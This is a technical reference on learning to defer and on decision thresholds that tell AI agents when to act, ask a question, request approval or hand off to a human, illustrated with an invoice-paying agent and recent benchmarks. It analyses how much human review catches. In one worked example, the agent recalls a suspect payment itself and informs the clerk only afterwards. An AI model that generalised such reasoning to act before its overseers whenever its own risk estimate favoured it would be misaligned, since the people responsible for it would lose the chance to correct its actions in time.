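Suppose 70% of invoices that announce a new bank account are genuine, and nothing in the file separates the genuine ones from the forged ones. An agent that gives each a 70% chance of being genuine is perfectly calibrated, and more training on the same kind of files can't raise its accuracy above 70%. But the clerk has spoken by phone to half of these suppliers, and is right about 98% of their invoices and 60% of the others. That averages 79%, so the agent should defer to the clerk.

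Deferring all these invoices raises accuracy from 70% to 79%. Deferring only the ones from suppliers the clerk has spoken to would raise it to 84%, assuming the agent does equally well on both halves. But the rejector has only the same file as the agent, and the file doesn't identify those suppliers. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the best available rejector can use only the reviewer's average accuracy over the hidden information. It matches the ideal rule only if, for each x, the hidden information never changes whether the reviewer or the model is better.

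If the file did record the phone calls, a rejector could learn to use them, but calibration alone wouldn't ensure that it did. A rejector that gave an estimate of 79% for every changed account would still be perfectly calibrated and would still send the clerk too many invoices. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a calibrated rejector is optimal exactly when it distinguishes cases finely enough to separate those the reviewer should decide from those the model should. The more finely the reviewer's expertise varies from case to case, the more of it the rejector has to reproduce, and in the extreme it would reproduce so much that the reviewer might no longer be needed.

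The clerk could recover the missing five points by returning invoices from unfamiliar suppliers to the agent, but the standard theory has no such step. Another approach combines the agent's answer with the clerk's, which adds some of the hidden information but requires the clerk to look at every invoice.

### Collecting the reviewer's decisions

All these methods learn from cases that a person has already judged, and companies may have few such cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in online fraud detection, where analysts might review 5% of purchases. Standard learning to defer requires an analyst's decision on every training case. The cases that analysts review are also unusual, because the existing system sends them the ones where the model has low confidence. A method that predicts the missing decisions from these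 cases may be badly wrong about ordinary purchases. The problem recurs whenever the company updates the system, because the cases it didn't defer have no human decision.

Leitão and colleagues also object to joint training. A model that has specialized away from the deferred cases can't advise the analysts on them or take over if the analysts are unavailable. They suggest training the model first and the assignment rule afterwards, as post-hoc methods do. Only the rule then needs some cases with a human decision. They also point out that the standard rule ignores how many cases the reviewers can handle, and that nobody learns whether a declined purchase was fraudulent.

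Several researchers have tried to reduce how many human decisions are needed. Mozannar and Sontag used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with human labels to train a model of when people err, then used it to estimate the missing human results for another 50,000. The resulting system was 96.29% accurate, compared with 95.22% for the simulated human annotator alone. A system that compared separately trained confidence scores reached 95.09%, so deferral improved on the annotator only when the system learned it well. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* uses active learning, in which the system chooses the cases that need a human decision.

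Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, estimate the missing decisions with expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating missing data and refitting the model. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) deals with many experts who have each labelled only a few cases. It represents each expert by a handful of examples, each with the case, the right answer and the expert's answer, and uses that representation to generate artificial labels for the cases the expert hasn't labelled.

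These methods make better use of small samples, but they don't by themselves resolve the objection about unusual samples. Mozannar and Sontag chose their 5,000 labelled images at random, and Leitão and colleagues say a working fraud team doesn't choose cases that way. A company could get closer to random sampling by also sending reviewers a small random share of ordinary cases.

### Correcting the reviewer's answer

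So far the system has adopted whatever answer the reviewer gives. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows what the system can gain by correcting that answer first. Its example is a weather forecaster who tracks daily changes well but always predicts temperatures that are too high. Suppose the forecasts are two degrees too high on average, with a further random error whose average square is 0.25. Their average squared error is then 2² + 0.25 = 4.25. If the system's own forecast has an average squared error of 3, paying for the forecaster's seems pointless. But subtracting two degrees lowers the forecaster's error to 0.25, which makes the forecast worth buying at any fee below 3 − 0.25 = 2.75.

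In their method, the system makes its own prediction h, decides whether to pay an expert, and fixes a correction function Δ before seeing the expert's answer M. The final prediction is

M + Δ(M − h),

so the correction can depend on how far the expert disagrees with the system. The difficulty is that the system learns the correction only from answers it has bought. An expert may look poor at the start merely because the correction is still crude, and if the system stops asking, the correction never improves. The method therefore adds a bonus to experts whose corrected accuracy is still uncertain. Under the paper's assumptions, its regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T · log(T + 1), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The comparison is with a policy that knows the best expert and the best correction within the permitted class.

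On four data streams, one synthetic and three of weather measurements, the system's average cost, including fees, was 2 to 7% lower than that of the best of seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. On two of the weather streams the system asked an expert in every round that counted, so the gain there can't have come from choosing when to ask. When Montreuil and colleagues raised the fee on one of these streams in steps to about fifty times its original level, the share of rounds in which the system asked fell from 96% to 0.1%. Its cost stayed below that of all seven alternatives at each of the six fees they tested.

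The experts in these experiments were simulated sensors and machine-learning models, whose errors may be more regular than a person's. The theory also assumes that the system receives the true outcome after every round and that asking the expert doesn't affect that outcome. Both assumptions are reasonable for temperatures. The first would often be false for the invoice agent, because the company may never find out whether a payment the clerk blocked was genuine.

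## How the threshold depends on stakes, reviewer accuracy and delay

The rules so far mostly count every wrong answer as one unit of loss, but the invoice agent needs a rule that measures loss in money. The rule must also account for a clerk who misses some bad payments, stops some good ones and takes time to reply. The derivation below is original to this reference and uses only Chow's comparison of expected losses.

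### One action and three choices

Let p be the probability that a proposed action is wrong. A right action brings a benefit B and a wrong one a loss L. If the agent acts alone, the expected value is

(1 − p)B − pL.

If it asks for approval, the reviewer either lets the action through or blocks it, and a blocked action is worth nothing. The catch rate s is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer blocks, and the false-block rate f is the share of right actions that the reviewer blocks. The review costs c and the delay costs d. The expected value is then

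(1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − s)L − c − d.

Review therefore adds psL, the losses the reviewer prevents, and takes away (1 − p)fB + c + d, the benefits the reviewer blocks by mistake plus the cost of asking. The gain is larger when p exceeds the deferral threshold

p\* = (fB + c + d) / (sL + fB).

The agent can also drop the action, which is worth 0. Review beats dropping when p is below

((1 − f)B − c − d) / ((1 − f)B + (1 − s)L).

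For the invoice agent, B is 10 and L is 1,000. Suppose the clerk catches 90% of wrong payments and blocks 3% of right ones, and the time and delay of each review amount to a loss of 2. Then p\* is 2.3 / 900.3, or about 0.26%, and the upper limit for asking the clerk is 7.7 / 109.7, or about 7.0%. The agent should pay on its own when the probability that a payment is wrong is below 0.26%, ask the clerk when it is between 0.26% and 7.0%, and leave the invoice unpaid when it is higher, because too many wrong payments would get past the clerk.

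With a perfect reviewer (s = 1 and f = 0), the threshold simplifies to (c + d) / L. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives this version for language models that either carry out a decision or escalate it to a person. Chow's threshold is the same formula with L = 1 and no penalty for delay.

### Why high stakes don't justify a weak reviewer

Now suppose the clerk catches only 13.6% of wrong payments, the rate that Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports for testers approving a coding agent's commands. The deferral threshold rises to 1.69% and the upper limit falls to 0.88%, so review is not the best choice at any value of p. The agent should pay when p is below B / (B + L), or 0.99%, the point where paying and dropping the payment are equally good, and drop the payment otherwise.

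Review has the most to offer exactly at that point, where acting and dropping are equally good. Putting p = B / (B + L) into the value of review gives the condition for a review region to exist at all:

(s − f) · BL / (B + L) > c + d.

The fraction BL / (B + L) is always smaller than B, so a review can't be worth more than (s − f)B before its costs, however large the loss L is. For the weak clerk this limit is about 1.06, and a review costs 2, so even raising L from 1,000 to 1,000,000 doesn't make a review worthwhile. For that, the clerk would have to catch at least 23% of wrong payments, or a review would have to cost less than about 1.05.

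A weak reviewer's approval is only weak evidence that a payment is safe. If the payment is risky enough to need checking, it's still too risky to make after such a reviewer approves it, so the company may as well drop it without a review. This may seem odd, since people usually want a human check precisely when a mistake would be terrible.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that dropping an action loses little. B is the difference in value between doing a right action and leaving it undone. If a supplier would halt deliveries over an unpaid genuine invoice, B might be 500 instead of 10. Even the weak clerk is then worth asking when p is between 11% and 36%. A poor reviewer can be useful when acting wrongly and failing to act both cause large losses.

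Simpler models ignore the reviewer's accuracy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that an agent should have no autonomy once the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of reviewing it. Its formula for the best share of unreviewed actions includes the review cost, the harm and the spread of errors to later steps, but no catch rate. The conclusion is roughly right if the reviewer is perfect, but with the weak clerk, the company would pay for reviews that leave it worse off.

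### Horvitz's thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

The three regions long predate language-model agents. In medicine, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) defines two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the higher one, and test only in between. The test's reliability and risks help determine both thresholds.

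*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the idea to software that acts for a user. Horvitz's program, LookOut, read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

Horvitz assigns a utility to each of four outcomes: acting or not acting, when the user does or doesn't have a given goal. The expected utility of each choice is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user has the goal, and the lines for acting and not acting cross at a threshold. Asking adds a third line. It usually lies below the line for acting when the user is certain to have the goal, because the question is unnecessary, and above it when the user is certain not to. This gives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and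 asking and one between asking and acting. On Horvitz's scale, where a higher probability favours acting, the invoice agent with the good clerk drops a payment below 93.0%, asks up to 99.74% and pays above that. With the weak clerk, the line for asking passes below the point where the other two cross, and the middle region, where the agent asks, disappears.

The main difference is in the third line. Horvitz gives asking one utility if the user has the goal and another if not. The formula above writes these utilities as (1 − f)B − c − d and −(1 − s)L − c − d, which separates the reviewer's mistakes from the cost of the reviewer's time. This separation mattered less in LookOut because it asked users about their own wishes, which they were unlikely to get wrong, whereas a clerk can easily be wrong about whether a bank account is forged.

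Horvitz also lets the utilities change with the situation. An unwanted appointment window does more damage when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should require a higher probability before acting. If the user is in a hurry, doing nothing does more harm and the threshold falls. *CATWAY* (2026) uses the same three choices for robots, which execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. When rewritten in terms of s, f, B, L, c and d, its condition for executing is exactly p ≤ p\*.

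### Changing one quantity at a time

The table starts from the good clerk and changes one number in each row.

| Change | Review is best for p from | to |
|---|---|---|
| None (B = 10, L = 1,000, s = 0.9, f = 0.03, c + d = 2) | 0.26% | 7.0% |
| Loss falls to 100 | 2.5% | 39% |
| Loss rises to 10,000 | 0.026% | 0.76% |
| Benefit rises to 100 | 0.55% | 48% |
| Catch rate falls to 0.5 | 0.46% | 1.5% |
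| Catch rate rises to 0.99 | 0.23% | 39% |
| False-block rate rises to 0.2 | 0.44% | 5.6% |
| Review and delay cost 6 | 0.70% | 3.4% |
| Review and delay cost 9 | never | never |

Higher stakes mostly shift the review region towards an error probability of zero, without widening it. For an invoice with a 2% chance of error, review is the best choice when the loss is between about 127 and 3,750. Below that range the agent should pay, and above it the agent should drop the invoice. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that can check a stored fact before relying on it. Past a certain loss, checking is a waste because no answer from an imperfect checker would justify acting.

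Raising the reviewer's catch rate from 90% to 99% barely changes the lower limit, below which the agent should pay alone, but it raises the upper limit from 7% to 39%. The company gains mainly by sending the reviewer doubtful invoices that it would otherwise have left unpaid.

Catch rates and false blocks often rise and fall together. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) points out that a reviewer with broad power to overrule an agent can correct more of its mistakes but also spoil more of its right actions. Requiring evidence before the reviewer's decision takes effect reduces both the corrections and the spoiled actions. Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends on p. A percentage point of catch rate is worth pL/100, and a percentage point of false blocks costs (1 − p)B/100. For the invoice agent these are equal at p = 0.99%, and above that the company should care more about catching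 bad payments than about avoiding false blocks.

A handoff follows the learning-to-defer rule instead, because the reviewer can also fail at the task. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies this rule to a small model that can pass its task to a larger one, which succeeds with probability q at an extra cost γ. If we ignore the cost of the small model's remaining work, it should hand off when its probability of failure exceeds (1 − q) + γ / L. With q = 98%, γ = 2 and L = 1,000, this threshold is 2.2%. As L grows, the threshold approaches 2% instead of zero, because the larger model's failures also incur the loss L. A reviewer who can only block or approve never adds a new wrong action, so p\* has no such floor.

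The choice of L can also determine an experiment's result. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) scored a guard that decides whether a coding agent's actions need human approval. The penalty was 50 for allowing an action that should have been blocked and 1 for escalating a safe one. If every action is either safe or should be blocked, these penalties imply that the guard should escalate an action when the probability that it should be blocked exceeds 2%. Of the 125 deliberately difficult test actions, 31 should have been blocked. Escalating almost everything gave the lowest penalty, and Turan notes that a less extreme ratio would have changed this.

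### Delay and actions that can't wait

The value of d, treated as fixed so far, usually depends on how long the reviewer takes. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) sets separate penalties for interrupting a person, for the person's answer and for each period the task remains unfinished. In its model, the person is available in each period with probability a, so a single question waits 1/a periods on average, and longer if there's a queue.

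Suppose a review costs the clerk's employer 1 in working time and each hour of delay costs 0.5. If the clerk has a one-in-two chance of being free in any hour, the average wait is two hours and c + d = 2, as in the original example. If the chance is one in ten, the average wait is ten hours and the total cost is 6. Once the average wait passes about 15 hours, review is never the best choice, even though the clerk still catches 90% of wrong payments. An agent can reduce the cost of delay by doing other work while it waits. Wang and colleagues show that when an agent has other work to do, it can be better to ask earlier.

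*Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 1997) distinguishes urgency, where the loss from delay grows steadily, from a deadline, before which delay does almost no harm. The deadline may be uncertain. Delay can also shrink the benefit of acting. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) models this for emergency medicine with linear and exponential declines. As a treatment becomes less useful, it takes a higher probability of disease to justify it, so the threshold rises while the doctor is still deciding. In one simulated breathing emergency, the paper's program, Protos, stopped calculating after 20 seconds, but it continued for 40 when delay was made less harmful.

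In some cases the delay is the main danger. Suppose the invoice agent finds that a payment may have gone to a forged account, and the bank can still recall it. A justified recall saves 1,000, and a mistaken one costs 10 in apologies to the supplier. If waiting for the clerk would halve the chance of recovering the money, and the clerk's time costs 1, the agent should recall the payment at once, and can tell the clerk afterwards, unless the probability of a false alarm is above about 98.5%.

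The harm from waiting depends on what happens in the meantime, which Horvitz and Seiver call the default state of control. Waiting to pay an invoice leaves the money safely in the company's account, so it is less harmful than waiting to recall a payment that went to a thief.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports problems with two defaults in software assistants that managed meetings for the researchers' own group. In an early version, an assistant that had asked whether its user would attend would wait indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself, and one assistant then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting by mistake. A later version compared whole plans, such as asking the user, postponing the meeting by 15 minutes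 to allow time for a reply, and then deciding alone if none came. Postponing was also disruptive, but less so than either failure.

### Errors in the estimate of p

The agent doesn't know p, and the cost of getting it wrong grows with the stakes. If the agent should have asked but acted alone, the expected loss compared with asking is

(p − p\*) · (sL + fB).

An agent that estimates the risk at 0.2% when it's really 2% pays without asking and loses 15.7 per payment compared with asking the clerk. Asking when the risk is really close to zero wastes at most 2.3. With a good clerk, the agent should therefore guard more against underestimating the risk than overestimating it. Shaikh proves that for handoffs between models, the estimate's calibration error limits the excess cost, and argues that improving calibration matters more than refining the decision rule.

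The same rule applies when the agent is uncertain about p itself. Horvitz and Rutledge note that a system forced to act immediately should use the average of the probabilities it considers possible. Suppose the agent sees a 90% chance that an invoice is ordinary, with a 0.1% risk, and a 10% chance that the supplier's account was hacked, with a 20% risk. The average is 2.09%, nearly all of it from the less likely case. An agent that reports only the most likely value, 0.1%, would pay without asking.

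When losses are very large, any estimate of p near the threshold is mostly guesswork, because the necessary precision is unattainable in practice. At L = 1,000,000, p\* for the good clerk is about one in 390,000. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below that would take nearly 1.2 million test cases with no errors.

Language models also apply thresholds poorly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked whether to act on it or escalate. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from 53% to a fitted value above 100%, and larger models weren't consistently more cautious. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Telling one small model that an error was four times as bad as escalating raised its share of correct choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%.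 Letting it also reason before answering raised the share to 78.8%.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found an even weaker response in 12 small open models. Offering "I abstain" as a reply raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%, but then raising the required probability of being right from 50% to 90% changed that rate by less than one percentage point. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' scores on hard questions turn sharply negative as the penalty for errors rises.

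A company is probably better off comparing p with p\* in ordinary code, outside the model. This ensures that a stricter threshold never leads to more unreviewed actions, but it doesn't correct a bad estimate of p. When Moon calibrated an external threshold on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, the threshold did worse at the 75% level than simply offering the option to abstain.

### Losses that nobody can price

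One objection is that L is often unknowable. The loss from paying a forged invoice is the amount printed on it, but there is no such figure for leaking a patient's records or causing a death. Even the burden of an interruption is hard to measure. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) say in *Magentic-UI* that they lacked a reliable signal for when their web agent should interrupt its user, and chose its instructions by informally trying the system.

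One reply is that any threshold implies how large a loss an error is, even if nobody states it. LookOut let users set the two probabilities directly, and Horvitz observes that this choice implies a set of utilities. If the invoice company sends payments to the good clerk only when the risk exceeds 1%, it is treating a wrong payment as a loss of about 255. A manager who thinks that figure is far too low has a reason to lower the threshold.

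Horvitz and Rutledge show how to put a price even on a risk to life. They ask what chance of instant death a person would accept in exchange for an immediate cure. They measure that chance in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death), which they can convert into money. This works for small risks to someone who can answer the question, but it's much less convincing when the person at risk is a stranger who hasn't been asked.

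The alternative is a fixed rule for a whole class of actions, such as "never pay a new bank account without approval". Scerri and colleagues added such rules after users wanted to guarantee that certain decisions would come to them. To follow the bank account rule, the agent only has to recognise that an account is new, which is far easier than distinguishing a risk of one in 100,000 from one in a million.

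Such rules still cost money. When an invoice from a long-standing supplier has a 0.1% risk of error, asking the good clerk costs an average of 1.40 more than paying immediately, so requiring approval for 10,000 such invoices a year would cost the company 14,000. Limiting the rule to new accounts would avoid most of that cost.

Taken literally, one argument for fixed rules, that no benefit can make up for certain losses, supports forbidding an action rather than requiring approval for it. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* calls these losses lexicographic costs and accepts that they can justify a restriction that lowers expected welfare. But if L is infinite and the reviewer misses even one wrong action in a thousand, the upper limit on p falls to zero along with p\*, and the agent should never take the action, even with approval. A rule that permits the action after approval needs another justification,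 such as that the decision belongs to the person who will bear the loss, or that the agent's estimate of p is too unreliable to use.

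## Clarifying questions, approval requests and full handoffs

The formula for p\* describes a reviewer who can only approve or block a proposed action, which fits an approval request but not the other two forms of deferral. With a clarifying question, the agent asks for a fact it lacks and then acts on the answer itself. In a full handoff, the reviewer takes over the task and any work the agent has already done.

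An agent may need to ask a clarifying question, request approval and hand off control in a single task. Mozannar and colleagues describe an employee who asks their web agent to book a shuttle to work. The agent can ask for the pick-up spot and request approval before it books. If the website shows a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep software out, the employee can take over the browser and solve it.

Approvals seem to be a small part of why agents stop. Anthropic studied when its coding agent, Claude Code, pauses for its user, and gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) lists the main reasons. The agent paused to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to ask for missing credentials or access in 12%, and to seek approval in 11%, the only one of these needs that a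 plain "yes" would settle.

### The value of a question

A question is worth as much as the answer is expected to improve the decision. Decision theorists call this the expected value of information, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents. Let b(θ) be the probability the agent gives to each possibility θ, and U(θ, a) the value of action a if θ is true. The best choice without asking is worth

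V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a).

Each possible answer y would change the agent's probabilities to b_y. If asking costs c, the net value of the question is

Σ P(y) · V(b_y) − V(b) − c.

The agent should ask the question with the highest net value, provided that value is above zero.

Suppose an invoice fits two purchase orders, and the agent gives order A a probability of 60% and order B 40%. Paying against the right order is worth 10. Paying against the wrong one is worth −100, rather than the usual −1,000, because the money still reaches a genuine supplier. Without asking, paying against A is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34, so the agent does better to leave the invoice unpaid, which is worth 0. If the clerk names the right order 98% of the time, following the clerk's answer is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8. Subtracting 2 for asking gives the question a net value of 5.8.

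This differs from asking whenever confidence is low. Dong and colleagues tested their method on a game that mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14, while the best confidence threshold they could find scored 11.49. Across all their tasks and penalties, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

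A question can also remove a lot of uncertainty without being useful. The agent may not know which warehouse received the goods, but it has no reason to ask if it would pay the same order either way. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that ask in order to reduce uncertainty with one that asks based on the value of the answer. On ambiguous questions, with one of the models tested, the uncertainty-based methods were about as accurate as the value-based method but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. On household cooking tasks, the value-based method satisfied 56 to 59% of the user's preferences, while a model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as often.

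Questions lose much of their value when the user can easily correct the result, because the correction gives the agent the same information as an answer would. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed such corrections, only their method reduced the combined number of questions and corrections. The invoice agent could invite corrections by drafting a payment for the clerk to change, but not by sending the money first. Language models simulated the users in these experiments, and the method looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that becomes useful only after a second one.

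### The value of an approval and of a handoff

For the same invoice, the agent could propose paying against order A and ask the good clerk to approve it. With a catch rate of 90%, a false-block rate of 3% and a cost of 2, the formula from the previous section gives

0.6 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 100 − 2 = −0.18,

slightly worse than leaving the invoice unpaid. Even a perfect reviewer would bring this only to 4, less than the question is worth, because a rejection stops the wrong payment without making the right one. If the clerk rejects the proposal and adds "use order B", the approval request has turned into a question.

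A handoff depends on how well the reviewer does the task. If the clerk succeeds with probability q and taking over costs k, it is worth

qB − (1 − q)L − k.

With q = 98% and k = 6, this is 1.8. The cost k is higher than the cost of a question because the clerk has to find out what the agent has already done. k also depends on what the agent leaves behind. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent at 181 points and had three models, including the one the agent ran on, take over the work. Successors that received a record of the earlier work needed 20 to 59% fewer steps at the median than those that received only the files, and solved 1 to 15 percentage points more of the tasks.

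The successors were models, which can read the full log in one go. A clerk with a queue of invoices probably won't, so a person might need a different kind of record. The full log had a median length of about 87,000 characters, including the task instructions, compared with about 10,000 for a written summary.

The record has to list what is finished as well as what remains, or the clerk might pay an invoice the agent has already paid. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, tested whether models taking over a task kept to earlier decisions, used updated facts and recognised completed operations. They compared an organised record of the work with the latest part of the conversation, cut to the same length. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 52.1% of tasks with the organised record, 44.7% with the latest part of the conversation and 57.9% with the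 complete history. The organised record raised the average scores of five of the six models over those with the latest part of the conversation, but lowered Kimi K2's.

Some actions may be half finished when a handoff happens. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) points out that the system must then either abort at once or finish the current step, and may need a safe way to reverse recent steps. If the clerk takes over halfway through a batch of payments, k includes the work of finding out which payments went through.

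### One invoice in four situations

The table keeps these costs and accuracies and changes the facts about the invoice. Leaving it unpaid is always worth 0.

| Situation | Pay alone | Ask which order | Request approval | Hand off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order A is 60% likely, order B 40% | −34 | **5.8** | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| Details in the file make order A 99% likely | **8.9** | 7.7 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| The order is clear, but there is a 5% chance of some other fault | 4.5 | 2.5 | **6.7** | 1.8 |
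| Neither order is right, and only the clerk can open a new one | −100 | −2 | −12 | **1.8** |

In the second row, asking the question would improve the decision by only about 0.8 but costs 2. In the third, the fault might be a duplicate, a wrong amount or something the agent hasn't thought of. Asking about the order wouldn't reveal the fault, but a clerk who looks at the whole payment might notice it.

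Approval cannot help in the fourth row because every payment the agent could propose is wrong. Even a perfect reviewer could only block them, which gives −2. The −12 comes from a clerk who misses one wrong payment in ten. However many wrong payments the reviewer catches, the invoice still needs someone who can do what the agent can't.

The ranking also depends on how many questions the agent needs to ask. In the first row, if the agent needed four questions instead of one to match the invoice, at 2 each, the clerk might as well take over.

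### Permission when every fact is known

An agent can also have all the facts and still need to ask. Suppose a manager tells the invoice agent to list the payments due this week. One invoice matches its order to the cent, and the bank account is the one the company has used for years. The agent has nothing left to find out about the invoice, but it would still need to ask before paying it because the manager only requested a list.

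A manager who says "yes" makes the payment authorised, whereas a clerk who checks for forgery is trying to detect something that is already true or false. The catch rate therefore doesn't describe approval well. Asking is worthwhile if the average loss from paying without permission, including the manager's lost trust, exceeds the loss from asking. This can be true even when there is no chance of a mistake about the invoice.

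An agent can sometimes find out whether it has permission without asking anyone. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work inside companies, defines authorisation as depending on the request, the state of the world and the company's rules. The same request can therefore be authorised in one setting and prohibited in another, and the agent has to check the company's records to find out which. If a written rule lets the agent pay matched invoices under 500, it only needs to look up the rule, but if no rule covers the payment, it needs approval from someone with the authority to give it.

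### DelegationBench

Pochampally's benchmark, DelegationBench, has a model choose among four separate responses: act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Each of its 156 short scenarios includes an instruction, some context and one proposed action, such as deleting a file or placing an order. Ninety-six of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs, twelve for each of four features: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action can be undone, and whether other people will see the result. Ten models judged every scenario five times.

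Three computer-science students also labelled every scenario, and they often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.543 on whether to act and 0.437 on which of the four responses to choose. At least two of them agreed on 149 scenarios. The majority favoured acting in 69 of these, asking permission in 71, requesting a fact in eight and refusing in one. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of whether a model should stop than of which form of deferral it should use.

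Whether the user had requested the action made the largest difference. Models chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the instruction no longer covered the action. The change affected the annotators less, and in eight of the twelve pairs most of them would still have acted. Higher stakes lowered the models' rate of acting by 0 to 65 points, whereas irreversibility lowered it for every model. Visibility to other people had little effect.

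The results for stakes and reversibility are the least certain, because 13 pairs also differed in some other way. Without those pairs, the effect of stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 41.7 points to 12.0, while the effect on Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 65 to 100. The result for each feature also comes from only three families of scenarios.

A high score on the benchmark doesn't show that a model responds to the right things. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule that agreed with the annotators' majority 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models. The rule's decision changed in only nine of the 48 pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the majority more often than any other model, at 73.4%, but raising the stakes didn't change how often it acted in any pair.

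Prompt wording also affected how often the models acted. Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios in five formats meant to be equivalent. The largest change in a model's rate of acting between formats ranged from 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. A threshold set with one prompt may therefore lead to quite different behaviour with another.

The models then had to carry out the same 48 tasks with simulated tools, without seeing a proposed action. All ten stopped to ask less often than when they were judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell the most, from 47.5% to 4.2%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell only from 19.2% to 15.8%. The models could ask in both settings, but the settings differed in several ways, including the response format and whether the prompt mentioned permission, so Pochampally can't say which difference caused the drop. Still, a company that tests its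 agent by asking "should you do this?" could badly overestimate how often the agent will stop to ask.

When a model did stop to ask, Pochampally replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The model then acted in 117 of the 120 cases where it had asked a simple permission question. Models acted less often after the other 107 questions: 75% of the time when the question mixed permission with a request for information, 65% when it offered alternatives, and 33% when it was about timing. This is what one would expect if "yes" grants permission but doesn't supply the missing information. In a separate test of refusals, no model took the denied action in any of 268 valid trials.

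Clear rules removed most of the difficulty. Three models given a written policy and all the relevant facts averaged 97.3 to 100% accuracy across cases that permitted the action and cases that required approval. A company can avoid many uncertain judgments by writing down what its agent may do. But the scenarios are short and invented, so they don't show how often real work falls outside such rules or what ordinary users would want.

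### What a single "defer" label hides

The learning-to-defer theory models only one kind of deferral, a full handoff with a constant penalty for the takeover. It doesn't describe approval requests, where a rejection may leave the task undone, or clarifying questions, where the result still depends on what the agent does with the answer.

A rejector with one "defer" option could correctly defer in the first, third and fourth rows of the table and still do badly, because it doesn't choose the form of deferral. If those three situations are equally common, choosing the best form each time is worth an average of 4.8 per invoice. Always asking which order to pay is worth 2.1, and always handing off is worth 1.8. Always requesting approval loses 1.8, so the company would do better to leave all those invoices unpaid.

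The theory can partly accommodate clarifying questions, approval requests and full handoffs by treating them as three experts with different penalties, as in the extensions to several experts. The training data would then have to include the outcome of each kind of request or handoff, which is missing from a record that reads only "escalated to accounts". The labels can also be hard to assign. In one of Pochampally's tests, when both permission and a fact were missing, 51 replies scored as requests for permission alone also named the missing fact. Depending on how one counts those replies, the models were right between 29.6% and 100% of the time.

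The forms also fail in different ways. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates users who collaborate with an agent, and can take over at any point, from users who only approve its riskier steps. The paper raises the question of how to make the takeover smooth for collaborators. Approvers may stop paying attention and give meaningless approvals. Better notes would help collaborators take over but might do little to keep approvers attentive.

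### Narrowing the choice instead of deferring it

An agent can also rule out the worst actions and let a person choose among the rest. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* with 1,600 people who played a game about containing a forest fire. On each turn, the player chose one burning square to put out, and the fire then spread at random.

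An AI agent scored every burning square from 0 to 1. The system added a small random boost to every score except the highest, then offered the player the highest-scoring square and any other whose boosted score was within ε of it. At ε = 1 the player could choose any burning square, and at ε = 0 the player had almost no choice. The random boost makes the average result change smoothly with ε, so an algorithm can search for the best ε by trying a few values and concentrating on the promising ones.

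With ε at about 0.1, players did 29.65% better than people who played without help and 2.31% better than the AI agent alone. Most of the improvement over unaided people therefore came from the agent. But the players still improved slightly on the agent's performance, even though nobody had to decide when to trust it and when to overrule it.

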